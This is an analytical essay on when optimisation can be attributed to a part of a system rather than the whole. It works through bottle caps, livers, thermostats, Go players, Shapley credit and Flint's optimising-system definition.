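# Which Part Does the Optimising? Attributing Optimisation to Subsystems of Organisms and Machines

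## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisation is a process that brings about one of a small range of outcomes when many others were possible. Computer scientists use the word narrowly, for what an algorithm does when it searches a set of permitted solutions for the one that scores best on an objective function. Engineers use it more loosely for improving a product or a factory, and biologists apply it to organisms and to natural selection. People in these fields also tend to say which thing does the optimising, such as the algorithm or the brain. An attribution is a claim that a named part of a system does the optimising, rather than the whole system or some other part. Attributions are hard to justify because every part depends on other parts and every system is part of a larger one.

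Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the difficulty with a bottle cap and a liver in "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers", a short essay published on the online forum LessWrong in August 2018. He was criticising a style of definition under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or were scrambled at random. He later restated this style of definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*.

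A capped bottle keeps its water. If the cap is loose or has a hole in it, sooner or later the water evaporates or somebody knocks the bottle over. The cap makes a large difference to how much water the bottle will hold next week, so by the definition it optimises for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object and its designer is the one who wanted the water to stay inside. The wiki page *Defining optimization* treats the same case as a very small change that drastically narrows what can happen next, although we would not call it adding an optimiser.

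Filan did not find the cap example very compelling on its own, because a definition can exclude it by requiring that an optimiser be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism, and a cap is very easy to describe as a piece of rigid material. He therefore also used the example of his liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. Without a working liver, he would be dead and earn nothing. Holding the rest of his body fixed, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer than he is. By the definition, then, his liver optimises his bank balance about as well as a liver can.

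That also seems wrong. A liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and supplies chemicals for digestion. It affects income through its effect on health. Nothing in it detects income, so a pay rise or a bankruptcy doesn't change its work unless it changes how much the person drinks. Filan explains the connection without treating the liver as an optimiser of income. The liver evolved through selection for reproduction, and digestion is one of many things that must work for a person to earn a salary.

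In a later comment, he said it seemed pretty clear to him that a liver should count as an optimiser, since it does its various jobs mostly reliably and achieves homeostasis, the steady internal state that a body needs. He objected only to saying that it optimises income. "The liver optimises" is therefore an incomplete claim until someone supplies an objective, the quantity or outcome that the part supposedly optimises, and the same organ can deserve credit for one objective and not for another. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, report that medical teaching usually presents homeostasis as negative feedback around a set point, in which the body counteracts any departure from a fixed value. They criticise that picture, but it fits a household thermostat exactly.

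### A thermostat, part by part

A room has an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20°C. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a switch turns the heater on when the reading drops below 20°C and off when it returns to 20°C. The objective is to keep the air temperature close to 20°C.

The sensor, switch, heater and room together form an optimising system, meaning one that tends to move from many starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it. The room can start a winter evening at 8 or 17 degrees and will end up near 20 either way. If someone props the door open for five minutes, the temperature dips and recovers. The term comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) and describes the whole arrangement, including the room. Such a system has limits. If a window is open all night in January, the room may lose heat faster than the heater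 can supply it.

The system of thermostat and room divides fairly neatly into an engine, which does the optimising, and an object, which the engine optimises. The engine is the sensor, switch and heater, and the object is the air in the room. The system compensates for a disturbance to the object, such as cold air entering the room, but not for damage to the engine, such as a cut wire in the switch. Flint doubts that optimising systems in general can be divided this way, and a thermostat is an unusually easy case.

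An enabling part is one without which the result would fail, whether or not it does any optimising itself. The walls are enabling parts, like the bottle cap. Without them the heater could not keep up, but they would hold in heat just as well at 15 or 25 degrees as at 20. The heater is harder to classify. It supplies all the added warmth, but if the switch stuck shut, it would keep heating the room well past 20. The sensor supplies no warmth. Each of these parts is indispensable, but the regulating seems to belong to the loop they form together, so being indispensable cannot be what makes a part an optimiser. When a reader proposed a laxer test, Filan made the same point by replying that it would link the earth's crust to an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns.

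The creation process is whatever designed, trained or evolved a system, as distinct from the system at work. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) apply this distinction to the bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on AI systems that come to optimise as a result of their training. They say the optimiser is the human who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. All of that optimising was over before anyone filled the bottle. The thermostat had designers too, but it still returns the room to 20 degrees long after they finished their work. Flint draws the same distinction for a tree, saying that natural selection may be how that kind of seed came to exist, but it is not what drives this tree's growth.

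### Selection and control

A thermostat cannot run several versions of an evening and keep the one with the best temperature. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap example to Filan in conversation, distinguished processes that can do this sort of thing from those that cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski found that what counts as a possibility differs from one process to another.

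Selection is optimisation that generates options, evaluates them and keeps the better ones. Demski's example is a search method called simulated annealing. The program constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, scores it and tries another. Early in the run it often accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, but it does this less often as the run goes on. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. Trying a bad candidate only uses computing time and does not make any other candidate better or worse.

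Control is optimisation that steers one course of events towards a target and has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors and actuators to fly a single path, and a wrong turn early on changes what it can still reach. *Control vs Selection* (2024), an essay that uses Demski's terms, illustrates selection, by contrast, with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back, so that the user can find the target by visiting places and returning.

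The amount of optimisation is much easier to measure in the first kind. Simulated annealing has explicit options and an explicit scoring rule, so one can compare its output with a candidate picked at random. To say that the missile did better than chance, one must first decide what else it might have done, and the missile need not contain a scoring rule. Demski calls that situation "very subjective". Attribution has the same problem, because crediting one part of a controller with its share of the result also requires deciding what would have happened otherwise.

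Some authors do not count control as optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization* reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally. Hubinger said on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had settled on a very mechanistic definition. That definition excludes both thermostats and bottle caps. Demski thinks the two are quite different, because a bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A plant is something like a very complicated thermostat, though no single part of it seems to represent the target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where the object it is chasing is, yet work from formulae and never search. A definition that excludes thermostats, plants and guided missiles will be of little use for asking what optimises in a living body.

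Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, drew a similar distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). A linear program solver, which finds the best values that a set of linear constraints allows, runs an optimisation algorithm but does not push the world in any direction. A simple learning agent that works from a table of stored values comes to push its surroundings in one direction, even though no optimisation algorithm runs inside it. Demski thought Skalse's distinction was the same as his own but more narrowly defined.

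Selection and control have clear central cases, but the line between them is disputed, and Demski tried several ways of drawing it. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because a thermostat with a flawless sensor is still a controller, while stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works from imperfect feedback and is in his view solidly selection. Another idea was that in selection, earlier choices do not affect the later ones available. But a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same machines to choose from at every turn, and Demski still calls the gambler's problem one of control, because every pull wins or loses real money. He preferred to contrast processes in which only the final output counts with processes in which each step does. Natural selection does not fit this contrast well, because it is a clear case of selection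 but has no final output. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) draws a related line between behaviour that some process has selected, like antibiotic resistance in bacteria, and behaviour that predictions guide, like a hacker's. One reader objected that gradient descent hardly looks like selection, because it has no pool of candidates to cull.

Selection and control processes can also contain one another, which Demski discusses under the heading "Processes Within Processes". A chess program playing a real game is a controller, because every move counts and it can't take any back. But to choose a move it evaluates many candidates, so it contains a selection process. One can judge the program by the games it wins, or judge the search by how well it picks moves that score highly in the program's own model of the game. A search that does this perfectly with a bad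 model will lose. Designers also often use search to find a good controller, for example by training a network in a physics simulation before it ever moves a robot. And a clever search is partly a controller itself, because it can't recover the computing time each evaluation uses, so it has to choose well what to try next. The question "Which part of the chess program optimises?" therefore has at least two decent answers. The search optimises the move's score in the model, and the program as a whole optimises the result of the game.

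At the end of the essay, Demski wonders whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A selection process looks like control when viewed from outside, considering only how its one output does in the world. Looking inside a controller for the pieces that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans means treating its task as a problem that a search could solve. Some objects might suit one analysis more than the other, and a chess program might suit both. Demski admitted he was still somewhat confused about this. Yudkowsky's current wording in LessWrong's *Optimization* entry, which he edited in May 2026, similarly describes optimisation as "a viewpoint we take on a process", one that makes the outcome easy to predict by supposing that something forced it towards a target. But the entry's next sentence describes the process as searching for actions and plans,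 which sounds like a mechanism.

Even if optimisation is a viewpoint, some attributions of it can be better than others because they lead to better predictions. If we assume that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees, we can predict what the heater will do when the door opens. Assuming that the wall has the same aim doesn't help us predict anything about the wall.

### Four requirements for an attribution

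None of these papers says what makes an attribution coherent. The four requirements below are a test devised for this report, and the reasons for them come from the examples of the thermostat and the liver.

1. It does not credit mere enabling parts. If the only reason for naming a part is that the result would fail without it, the walls qualify along with the sensor, and the liver gets its share of the salary.

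2. It survives redrawing the outer boundary. The thermostat stands in a house, whose owner chose the setting, and the house draws its current from a power station. Mentioning these things should not by itself take the regulation of the room away from the thermostat, which carries on while the owner is asleep. If credit moved outwards whenever someone described a larger system, it would never come to rest anywhere.

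3. It allows answers at two levels without contradiction. The owner uses the thermostat to stay comfortable, and the thermostat keeps the air at 20 degrees. Both statements can be true because the objectives differ. They come apart on the day the owner has a fever and would like 23: until someone turns the dial, the thermostat goes on holding the room at 20.

4. Some observation or intervention could show it wrong. A heater running constantly at low power might happen to balance the heat that leaks out at 20 degrees, and the room would look just as well regulated. A colder night would give it away, because a working thermostat runs the heater for longer and the constant heater lets the room cool. A candle under the sensor makes another test. If the loop is really in charge, the heater should cut out and the room should get cold.

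A system may have no part that meets all four. Flint thinks that a growing tree has no separate engine, and if he is right, no part of the tree does the optimising.

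## Crediting a part by what would happen without it

A mechanic can find out what a part does by taking it out and seeing what goes wrong. The removal test applies this idea to optimisation. It credits a part with the difference between the result with it and the result without it. Filan aimed his bottle cap and his liver at definitions of this kind, which rest on four premises:

1. An objective ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better.
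2. There is a definite answer to what would have happened without the part.
3. The gap between that outcome and the actual one measures the part's contribution.
4. A part that makes a large contribution optimises for the objective.

Filan attributed such definitions to Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Yudkowsky's gives a unit for measuring the part's contribution, and Oesterheld's restates the question in terms of probabilities.

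### Counting bits

*Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2008, starts from a ranking of outcomes and a measure of how many outcomes there are. For a finite set, the measure can simply be a count. To score an outcome, one counts all the outcomes that are at least as good, including the outcome itself, and divides by the total. These shares are often minuscule, so Yudkowsky takes a logarithm:

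bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Ten coins in a row can show 1,024 patterns of heads and tails. Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible and gets ten. Only 1 of the 1,024 patterns is that good, so the score is 10 bits. With nine heads, eleven patterns are at least as good, so the score drops to about 6.5 bits.

A plain count treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share with a probability. It assumes a default distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if the chooser does nothing or takes some default action. The score depends on how likely the default was to do at least as well as the actual outcome, so a score of two bits means the default had a one in four chance of doing so.

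Yudkowsky's baseline is the absence of optimisation. His measure is how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimisation process was present. A high score is therefore good evidence that some such process led to the outcome, but it doesn't show where that process is. Yudkowsky calls a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object because it serves people's purposes well, but the car didn't optimise itself.

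The removal test makes a large change to this measure by replacing "without any optimisation" with "without this part". Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a person choosing what to do, but taking a component out of a machine may leave everything that was doing the optimising in place, unable to get its result because a wall is missing.

This method gives the cap and the liver a lot of credit for objectives for which they are only enabling parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open bottle has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being full in a month and that a capped one is certain to be. The cap is then credited with 10 bits, as many as the person who got ten heads. Suppose also that without a working liver Filan would have had a one in a million chance of reaching his present bank balance. His liver is then credited with about 20 bits.

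Yudkowsky sets further conditions for calling something an optimiser. Assuming a mind with certain preferences and a certain power must shorten the total description of what we observe, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, we can describe its behaviour without adding that it wants to land that way. He expects the concept of optimisation to be useful when we can disturb a system and still predict a narrow final result, even though we can't predict the intermediate steps.

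These conditions exclude the cap, as Filan accepted. They may well exclude the liver too, at least as an optimiser of income. After a heavy meal, the liver's chemistry is hard to follow in detail, but it is fairly easy to predict that the blood will return to roughly normal, so it is useful to describe the liver as regulating blood chemistry. Adding that it aims at a high bank balance would lengthen the description without helping us predict anything more about the liver.

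But the conditions make attribution depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky himself says that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain as moving parts and have no use for talk of what the person wants. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it odd that an algorithm might stop counting as an optimiser for the programmer who wrote it, who knows where it will end up. Another replied that the programmer can still work out how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimiser, which is all the measure requires. This answers the complaint about the measure but doesn't help with the extra conditions, which do depend on whether the observer has a better description.

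A third commenter thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the surroundings, and someone must decide how much of them to hold fixed. Yudkowsky noted that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only had to write it once, while the program has to optimise every game afresh. The program gets credit for its wins if the baseline is a computer that makes random legal moves, but the process that created it gets the credit if the baseline is a world in which nobody wrote the program.

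### Letting goals compete

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a low probability under "no optimisation" proves little until we compare it with the probability under "optimisation". Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that no optimiser is present, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

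Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the comparison that this reader asked for. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, used it to assign goals to physical objects. His purpose was ethical. He wanted to define what it would mean to satisfy everyone's preferences in a world where nobody has listed in advance who the agents are. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, and a "structure" is any pattern on a finite group of cells. The probability that a structure has a given goal is

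P(goal | structure) = P(structure | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(structure)

P(structure | goal) is the chance that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. P(goal) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher value. P(structure | goal) is lower if many other structures would serve the goal equally well. Oesterheld points out that we don't normally credit an object with wanting entropy, a measure of disorder, to increase, because it increases with or without the object.

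A bottle cap illustrates the formula, again with invented numbers. A hundred small objects fit over the neck of a bottle, and five of them seal it. Someone who wants to keep the water in picks one of those five at random, so the chance of picking the cap is 1 in 5. For someone who doesn't care and picks from all hundred, it is 1 in 100. If we start with a 90 per cent probability that the person doesn't care, because that is the simpler hypothesis, and a 10 per cent probability that they want to keep the water in, then finding the cap on the bottle raises the 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. If fifty of the objects sealed the bottle, it would rise only to about 18 per cent.

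So the cap does well again, because Oesterheld's method explicitly treats "this is the structure's goal" and "this was the goal of an entity that chose the structure" as the same hypothesis. He argues that in a purely physical world there are no true intentions behind the structure to discover, and that the second version is easier to calculate with. This is a serious drawback for attribution, because the method doesn't distinguish the system at work from the process that created it, and so assigns the designer's goal to the cap.

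The formula works better for the liver. A chooser who wanted Filan to be rich would pick a working liver, and so would one who wanted him to be healthy. Health explains the liver at least as well as wealth does, and it is simpler to specify, because defining a bank balance requires the concepts of banks and money. Health should therefore get most of the probability. The bare removal test doesn't weigh the two objectives against each other; it only shows that the liver matters to each.

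*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related method, from Orseau and colleagues (2018), that infers from a system's behaviour the probability that it is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". The method assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes a random one, and it too favours simple goals. A cap takes no actions that could reveal a goal, so a method of this kind has a better chance of excluding it.

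### The Go player with a master behind him

The cap and the liver pass the removal test when they shouldn't. Filan later described a case that wrongly fails it in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted the case from a kind of thought experiment about moral responsibility, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the shooting, although she could not have avoided it.

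In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go. He imagines what would follow from various moves and plays those that make a win more likely. Shin Jinseo, a Go master, is standing behind him without his knowledge. If Filan vanished, died or began to play really badly, Shin would take over and play better than Filan can.

Suppose Filan wins 60 per cent of such games and Shin, who would replace him, would win 95 per cent. Removing Filan raises his side's chance of winning by 35 percentage points, so the test gives him a score of minus 35, as if he were trying to lose. If Shin goes home, nobody can take Filan's place, and his score becomes plus 60. Filan's score therefore depends on whether Shin is available, even though Filan has the same thoughts and plays the same moves either way.

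A reader doubted that the counterexample worked. If Filan's goal was for his side to win by any means, he failed to optimise for it when he played on instead of letting Shin play. If his goal was to win by himself, or to have fun, he was optimising well for that. The reader recognised that choosing goals to fit behaviour could go too far, because any behaviour succeeds perfectly at doing exactly what it does. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficulties that a good definition must resolve. The reader proposed allowing only goals that are simple in some background language, such as the concepts people ordinarily use. He credited Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, with a mathematical version of this requirement.

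But Filan doesn't know about Shin. He may want his side to win and not know the best way to make that happen. The reader concluded that we should judge a player's goal by the player's own beliefs, and gave an example. Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Anyone who inferred her goal from the actual results would say that she wants to destroy paintings.

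To avoid this, one can ask what the button would do on average across all the situations in which somebody has evidence like Alice's. But that requires prior probabilities for the situations. If we use the same priors for everybody, people who start from different priors will look foolish. The alternative is to work out Alice's own priors, but the reader regarded finding out how another mind represents the world as the central unsolved problem.

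The reply accounts well for the Go player, but it gives up the removal test. It relies on what guides the player's moves, which would be the same if nobody stood behind him. Similarly, the thermostat with a candle under its sensor has no beliefs, but we can still say that it regulates towards 20 degrees, because it acts on the sensor's reading. That reading can be wrong, while a wall has nothing that could be wrong in this way.

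### Dividing the credit

The removal test can also assign credits that add up to more than the result is worth. Suppose keeping a room at 20 degrees is worth 1 and failing to do so is worth 0. If the sensor, the switch and the heater are all necessary, removing any one of them loses the whole result, so each earns a credit of 1 and the credits add up to 3.

Redundancy produces the opposite error. Most people can live with one kidney. If either kidney is enough to keep the blood clean, removing only one makes no difference. Each gets a credit of 0, so the credits add up to 0, although removing both would be fatal. Shin and Filan are redundant in much the same way, except that the spare is better than the part in use.

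The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to divide credit for a joint result among the parts that produce it. One imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each part improves the result when it is added. A part's share is its average improvement over all the orders. The shares always add up to the value of the whole, because the improvements in each order do.

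The sensor, switch and heater can be added in six orders. Nothing works until all three are present, so the last part added gets the full credit of 1. Each part comes last in two of the six orders, so its average credit is 1/3. With the kidneys, the first one added does the whole job and the second contributes nothing. Each kidney comes first in one of the two orders, so its average credit is 1/2.

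| Parts | Removal credit of each | Sum | Shapley share of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, switch, heater | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Left kidney, right kidney | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Thermostat unit, heater | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last row shows the weakness of the repair. Manufacturers usually put the sensor and the switch in a single case, so it is natural to count them as one part. There are then only two parts, both necessary, and the heater's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though nothing physical has changed.

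Counting parts more finely distorts the credit further. When all n parts are necessary, each gets 1/n. If we count the heater's cable as 97 separate lengths, alongside the sensor, the switch and the heater, there are a hundred necessary parts. The cable then gets 97 per cent of the credit for regulating the room, and the sensor gets 1 per cent. Some versions of Shapley's method divide the credit between groups of parts and then within each group. This would stop the cable from gaining credit by being counted as many parts, but someone has to choose the groups.

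This matters less when people are sharing a bill, since everyone agrees on how many people there are. In a machine or a body, how to count the parts is part of the dispute. Shapley shares also don't separate optimisers from enabling parts. If the room can't stay warm without its walls, the walls get the same share as the sensor. The thermostat's share shrinks further if we also count the power station and its fuel supply, which are necessary too, but an attribution should not change just because we describe a larger system.

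### Comparing two states that differ in one place

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, has a more careful version of the idea. Two pages of its wiki, *Optimizer* and *Order-theoretic optimization*, allow that a system can undergo optimisation without containing an optimiser. But if the system has distinct regions, one can sometimes trace the optimisation to one of them. Suppose two complete states of the system differ only in that region. If one state leads to an optimising trajectory, a course of events that moves up the ranking of outcomes, and the other does not, that is good evidence for attributing the optimisation to the region.

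Two rooms might be identical except that a wire in one thermostat's switch is broken. On a winter evening the room with the working switch warms up to 20 degrees and the other stays cold, so the evidence points to the switch. This test checks whether any optimisation happens with and without a feature, while the bare removal test checks only how good the result is. That rules out the bottle cap, because water sitting in a capped bottle isn't moving towards anything better, so there is no optimising trajectory to attribute. But it doesn't rule out the walls, since two rooms that differ only in having or lacking an outside wall will also differ in whether they reach 20 degrees.

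*Optimizer* raises doubts about whether passing the test is sufficient. One could construct a system in which changing any single part produces optimisation and changing any larger collection of parts produces none. Suppose a heating system is wired through two switches, like the lights on a staircase, and the circuit is open. Flipping either switch closes the circuit, and the room begins to warm towards 20 degrees. Flipping both leaves it open. Each switch looks like the optimiser when we change it alone, but only the thermostat further along the circuit regulates the temperature.

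The wiki compares this to synergistic information, which two sources carry together but neither carries alone. If you learn the position of only one of two staircase switches, you learn nothing about whether the circuit is closed. Kidneys present the opposite problem. Two bodies that differ in only one kidney will both keep their blood clean, so the test detects no contribution from either kidney until it treats the pair as a single region. We therefore have to test combinations of regions as well as single ones, and a system with many parts has an enormous number of combinations.

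*Optimizer* adds that a region may stop being an optimiser if it moves elsewhere in the system or if its surroundings change. The more its surroundings can change before it fails, the more robust an optimiser it is. This suggests that keeping the part and varying everything else is a better experiment than removing it. A thermostat and heater moved to another room of about the same size will also hold that room at 20 degrees. A wall moved to another house will still hold in heat, but the heating there will set the temperature. A transplanted liver will still clear toxins from the recipient's blood, but it won't help earn a salary if the recipient is retired on a fixed pension.

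The cap is harder to exclude this way, because it will keep the water in any bottle with a matching neck. But it cannot adapt. If sealing the bottle somehow started making the water leak out, the cap would stay where it was.

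## Optimising systems that have no separate optimiser

The removal test starts with a part and measures its contribution. Alex Flint started with the whole system in *The ground of optimization*, and his definition of an optimising system does not require any part to be the optimiser. It uses four ideas:

1. The configuration space contains every arrangement that the system could be in.
2. The target set is a small group of these arrangements.
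3. The basin of attraction is a larger group that includes the target set. From anywhere in the basin, the system tends to move towards the target set.
4. A perturbation is a disturbance that shifts the system to a different arrangement on the way. An optimising system carries on towards the same target set afterwards.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint is standing. If somebody sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders will rebuild it in the morning. But some arrangements of the chamber are outside the basin. If the intruder scrambled the chamber so badly that no builders survived, no house would appear.

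Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system. If someone nudges a ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and nothing corrects the change. A satellite isn't one either, because a push moves it into a new orbit, where it stays. A capped bottle of water also isn't an optimising system. Flint takes the basin to be the arrangements in which the water is in the bottle. The target set is the same, so the system is already in it from the start. If we put a water molecule outside the bottle, the cap won't bring it back.

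A critic at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that Flint's choice of basin was arbitrary. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but never out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit the cap and end up inside. With Flint's narrow basin, a bottle with this cap is not an optimising system either, although it plainly collects water. If the basin includes water anywhere in the room, the bottle with the one-way cap counts as an optimising system and the bottle with the ordinary cap does not. That seems right, and it suggests drawing the basin widely and using the system's behaviour to decide whether it optimises.

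### Computing a square root

Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a guess in the direction that lowers an objective function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, each round replaces x with

x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

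If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so x rises by 0.2 to 1.2. The next guesses are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and they soon settle at about 1.414.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite x with 2 while the program is running. The slope at 2 is 16, so the next guess is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program goes through the same guesses again. Flint points out that this is unusual, since most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable halfway through.

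He is also wrong to say that the first guess can be any number. With a step size of 0.05, the basin for the positive root includes every number between 0 and about 2.6. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, −1.414, because the function has the same value at x and −x. A start at 0 stays there because the slope is zero. A start at 3 overshoots to −1.2 and ends at the negative root. A start at 5 jumps to −18 and then to about 1,141, and the guesses keep growing. A smaller step size would let the start at 5 reach the positive root, but not the start at −1.

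The program recovers from changes to x but very little else. Changing the code or the step size is likely to ruin the result. Flint therefore takes the system to be the physical computer, including the memory cells that hold x and the circuits that run the code. The value of x on its own is inert, and the rest of the machine optimises it.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

One of Flint's three measures for comparing optimising systems is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can recover from and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if somebody moves it to another street, but not if somebody overwrites critical code in its computer. A ball will roll to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier can stop it. A capable robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier,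 so the system is more robust with the robot than without it. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the ball near the weak end.

Duality is the degree to which the system divides into an engine and an object. A robot and the vase it moves divide as neatly as the thermostat and its room. If we shift the vase or put a chair in the way, a good robot will still get the vase to the right place, but cutting one wire in the robot can prevent it from doing so.

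Retargetability is the degree to which a small change can give a system a new target without reducing its competence. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers could make it move the vase to a different shelf just as competently. No similarly small change would make a ball come to rest halfway up the side of the valley.

A tree scores very differently from the robot. Flint imagines one growing in a closed region of soil and air, a hundred metres along each side. The target set contains the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. The tree will reach this set from a seed or a sapling. If someone cuts off a branch, the final shape will change but the tree will keep growing, and if someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. Flint says no machine can recover from comparable damage. The tree's retargetability is intermediate.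 To make it grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

Flint says it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimising. The best candidate is its DNA, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and a microscopic change can disable it. But every cell has its own copy, so changing a few copies has little effect on the tree. DNA also achieves nothing without the machinery of the cell, or the roots and leaves that collect water and energy. The leaves illustrate the difficulty better than the DNA does. They are part of what the tree is growing, and they supply the sugar it grows with, so they belong to both the object and the engine of optimisation.

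One reader of the essay replied that the absence of a separate engine doesn't show that the tree lacks goals. Its branches grow towards light, its roots grow towards water, and it drops its leaves when the season changes, so it seems to have some model of its surroundings. That may well be true, but it makes the whole tree a better candidate for the optimiser and doesn't help to identify a part that does the optimising.

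Another reader suggested measuring duality with information theory. On this measure, a group of components is an individual to the degree that its present state helps predict its next state, beyond what its surroundings already predict. The robot's atoms would score highly, because we can predict very little of what the robot will do from the vase and the room. In the tree, no such group reaches the target by itself. The measure could help find boundaries, but a brick's present state also predicts its next state very well, so a high score doesn't show that a part is optimising anything.

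### Planets, fuel pumps and livers

Flint applies his definition to Filan's question about the liver and income. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint compares asking whether it is the optimiser to asking which of a planet and a star is doing the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion". He thinks these questions wrongly assume that some part is uniquely responsible for what the whole does. He would drop the concept of an optimiser here and ask only whether the whole is an optimising system.

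The orbit is a good analogy for the tree but a poor one for the robot. A planet and a star pull on each other with equal force, and both circle their common centre of mass, so neither has a role that the other lacks. The robot and the vase have different roles, which we can discover by interfering with each in turn. An orbit is also not an optimising system by Flint's own definition, so we can learn little from it about systems that correct disturbances.

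The fuel pump is more like the liver, but a mechanic could answer the question about it. The pump delivers fuel to the engine, which burns it and turns the wheels, so the pump doesn't drive the car even though the car won't go without it. Flint is right that no part is uniquely responsible, because the car also needs its wheels and a road. But we can still answer the question for some parts. For example, we can know that the fuel pump is not the engine even if we can't say exactly where the engine ends.

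Flint accepts that the robot as a whole is the engine in its system. His more careful claim, which is much easier to accept, is that there is often no answer to whether an arbitrary piece of the robot is the engine. He says it would be a mistake to pick out the memory registers that hold the robot's code as the "true" engine, because they can't do anything without the rest of the machine. Similarly, the liver is a piece of the person, and the person is roughly the engine in the system that makes money. We may be unable to say how much of the salary is due to each organ, just as we couldn't say which piece of the thermostat's loop does the regulating.

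However, his own measure of retargetability can help narrow down which parts do the optimising. A change to a person's brain might lead them to pursue free time instead of money, just as skilfully. It is hard to think of a change to the liver that would do this. Liver damage would make the person worse at earning, but it wouldn't give them another aim. So we have a reason to exclude the liver without finding the engine's exact boundaries.

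A commenter on the essay noticed that this kind of interference works upstream of a decision but not downstream. To make a room warmer, one can turn up the thermostat's dial or tamper with the sensor so that it gives low readings. A stronger heater won't work, because the switch will turn it off sooner. This experiment separates the dial and the sensor from the heater and the walls. But a dial regulates nothing on its own, so the experiment shows where the target is set and may miss much of the machinery that reaches that target.

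A reader also proposed a way to get from whole systems back to the objects within them. An object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimising system for the task's target. A robot solves the task of moving a vase in this sense. The reader saw that an accounting program would qualify too, because together with a person it forms a system that tends towards correct accounts. He thought that requiring the system to withstand changes in the person's behaviour might exclude the program. That requirement would still not exclude the walls of a heated room, which don't depend on anyone's behaviour.

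### Earlier accounts of goal-directed behaviour

Scientists were defining purpose by convergence on a goal long before Flint's essay. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified the behaviour of animals and machines by how an object changes its surroundings and how outside events change the object. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became central to cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems and flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

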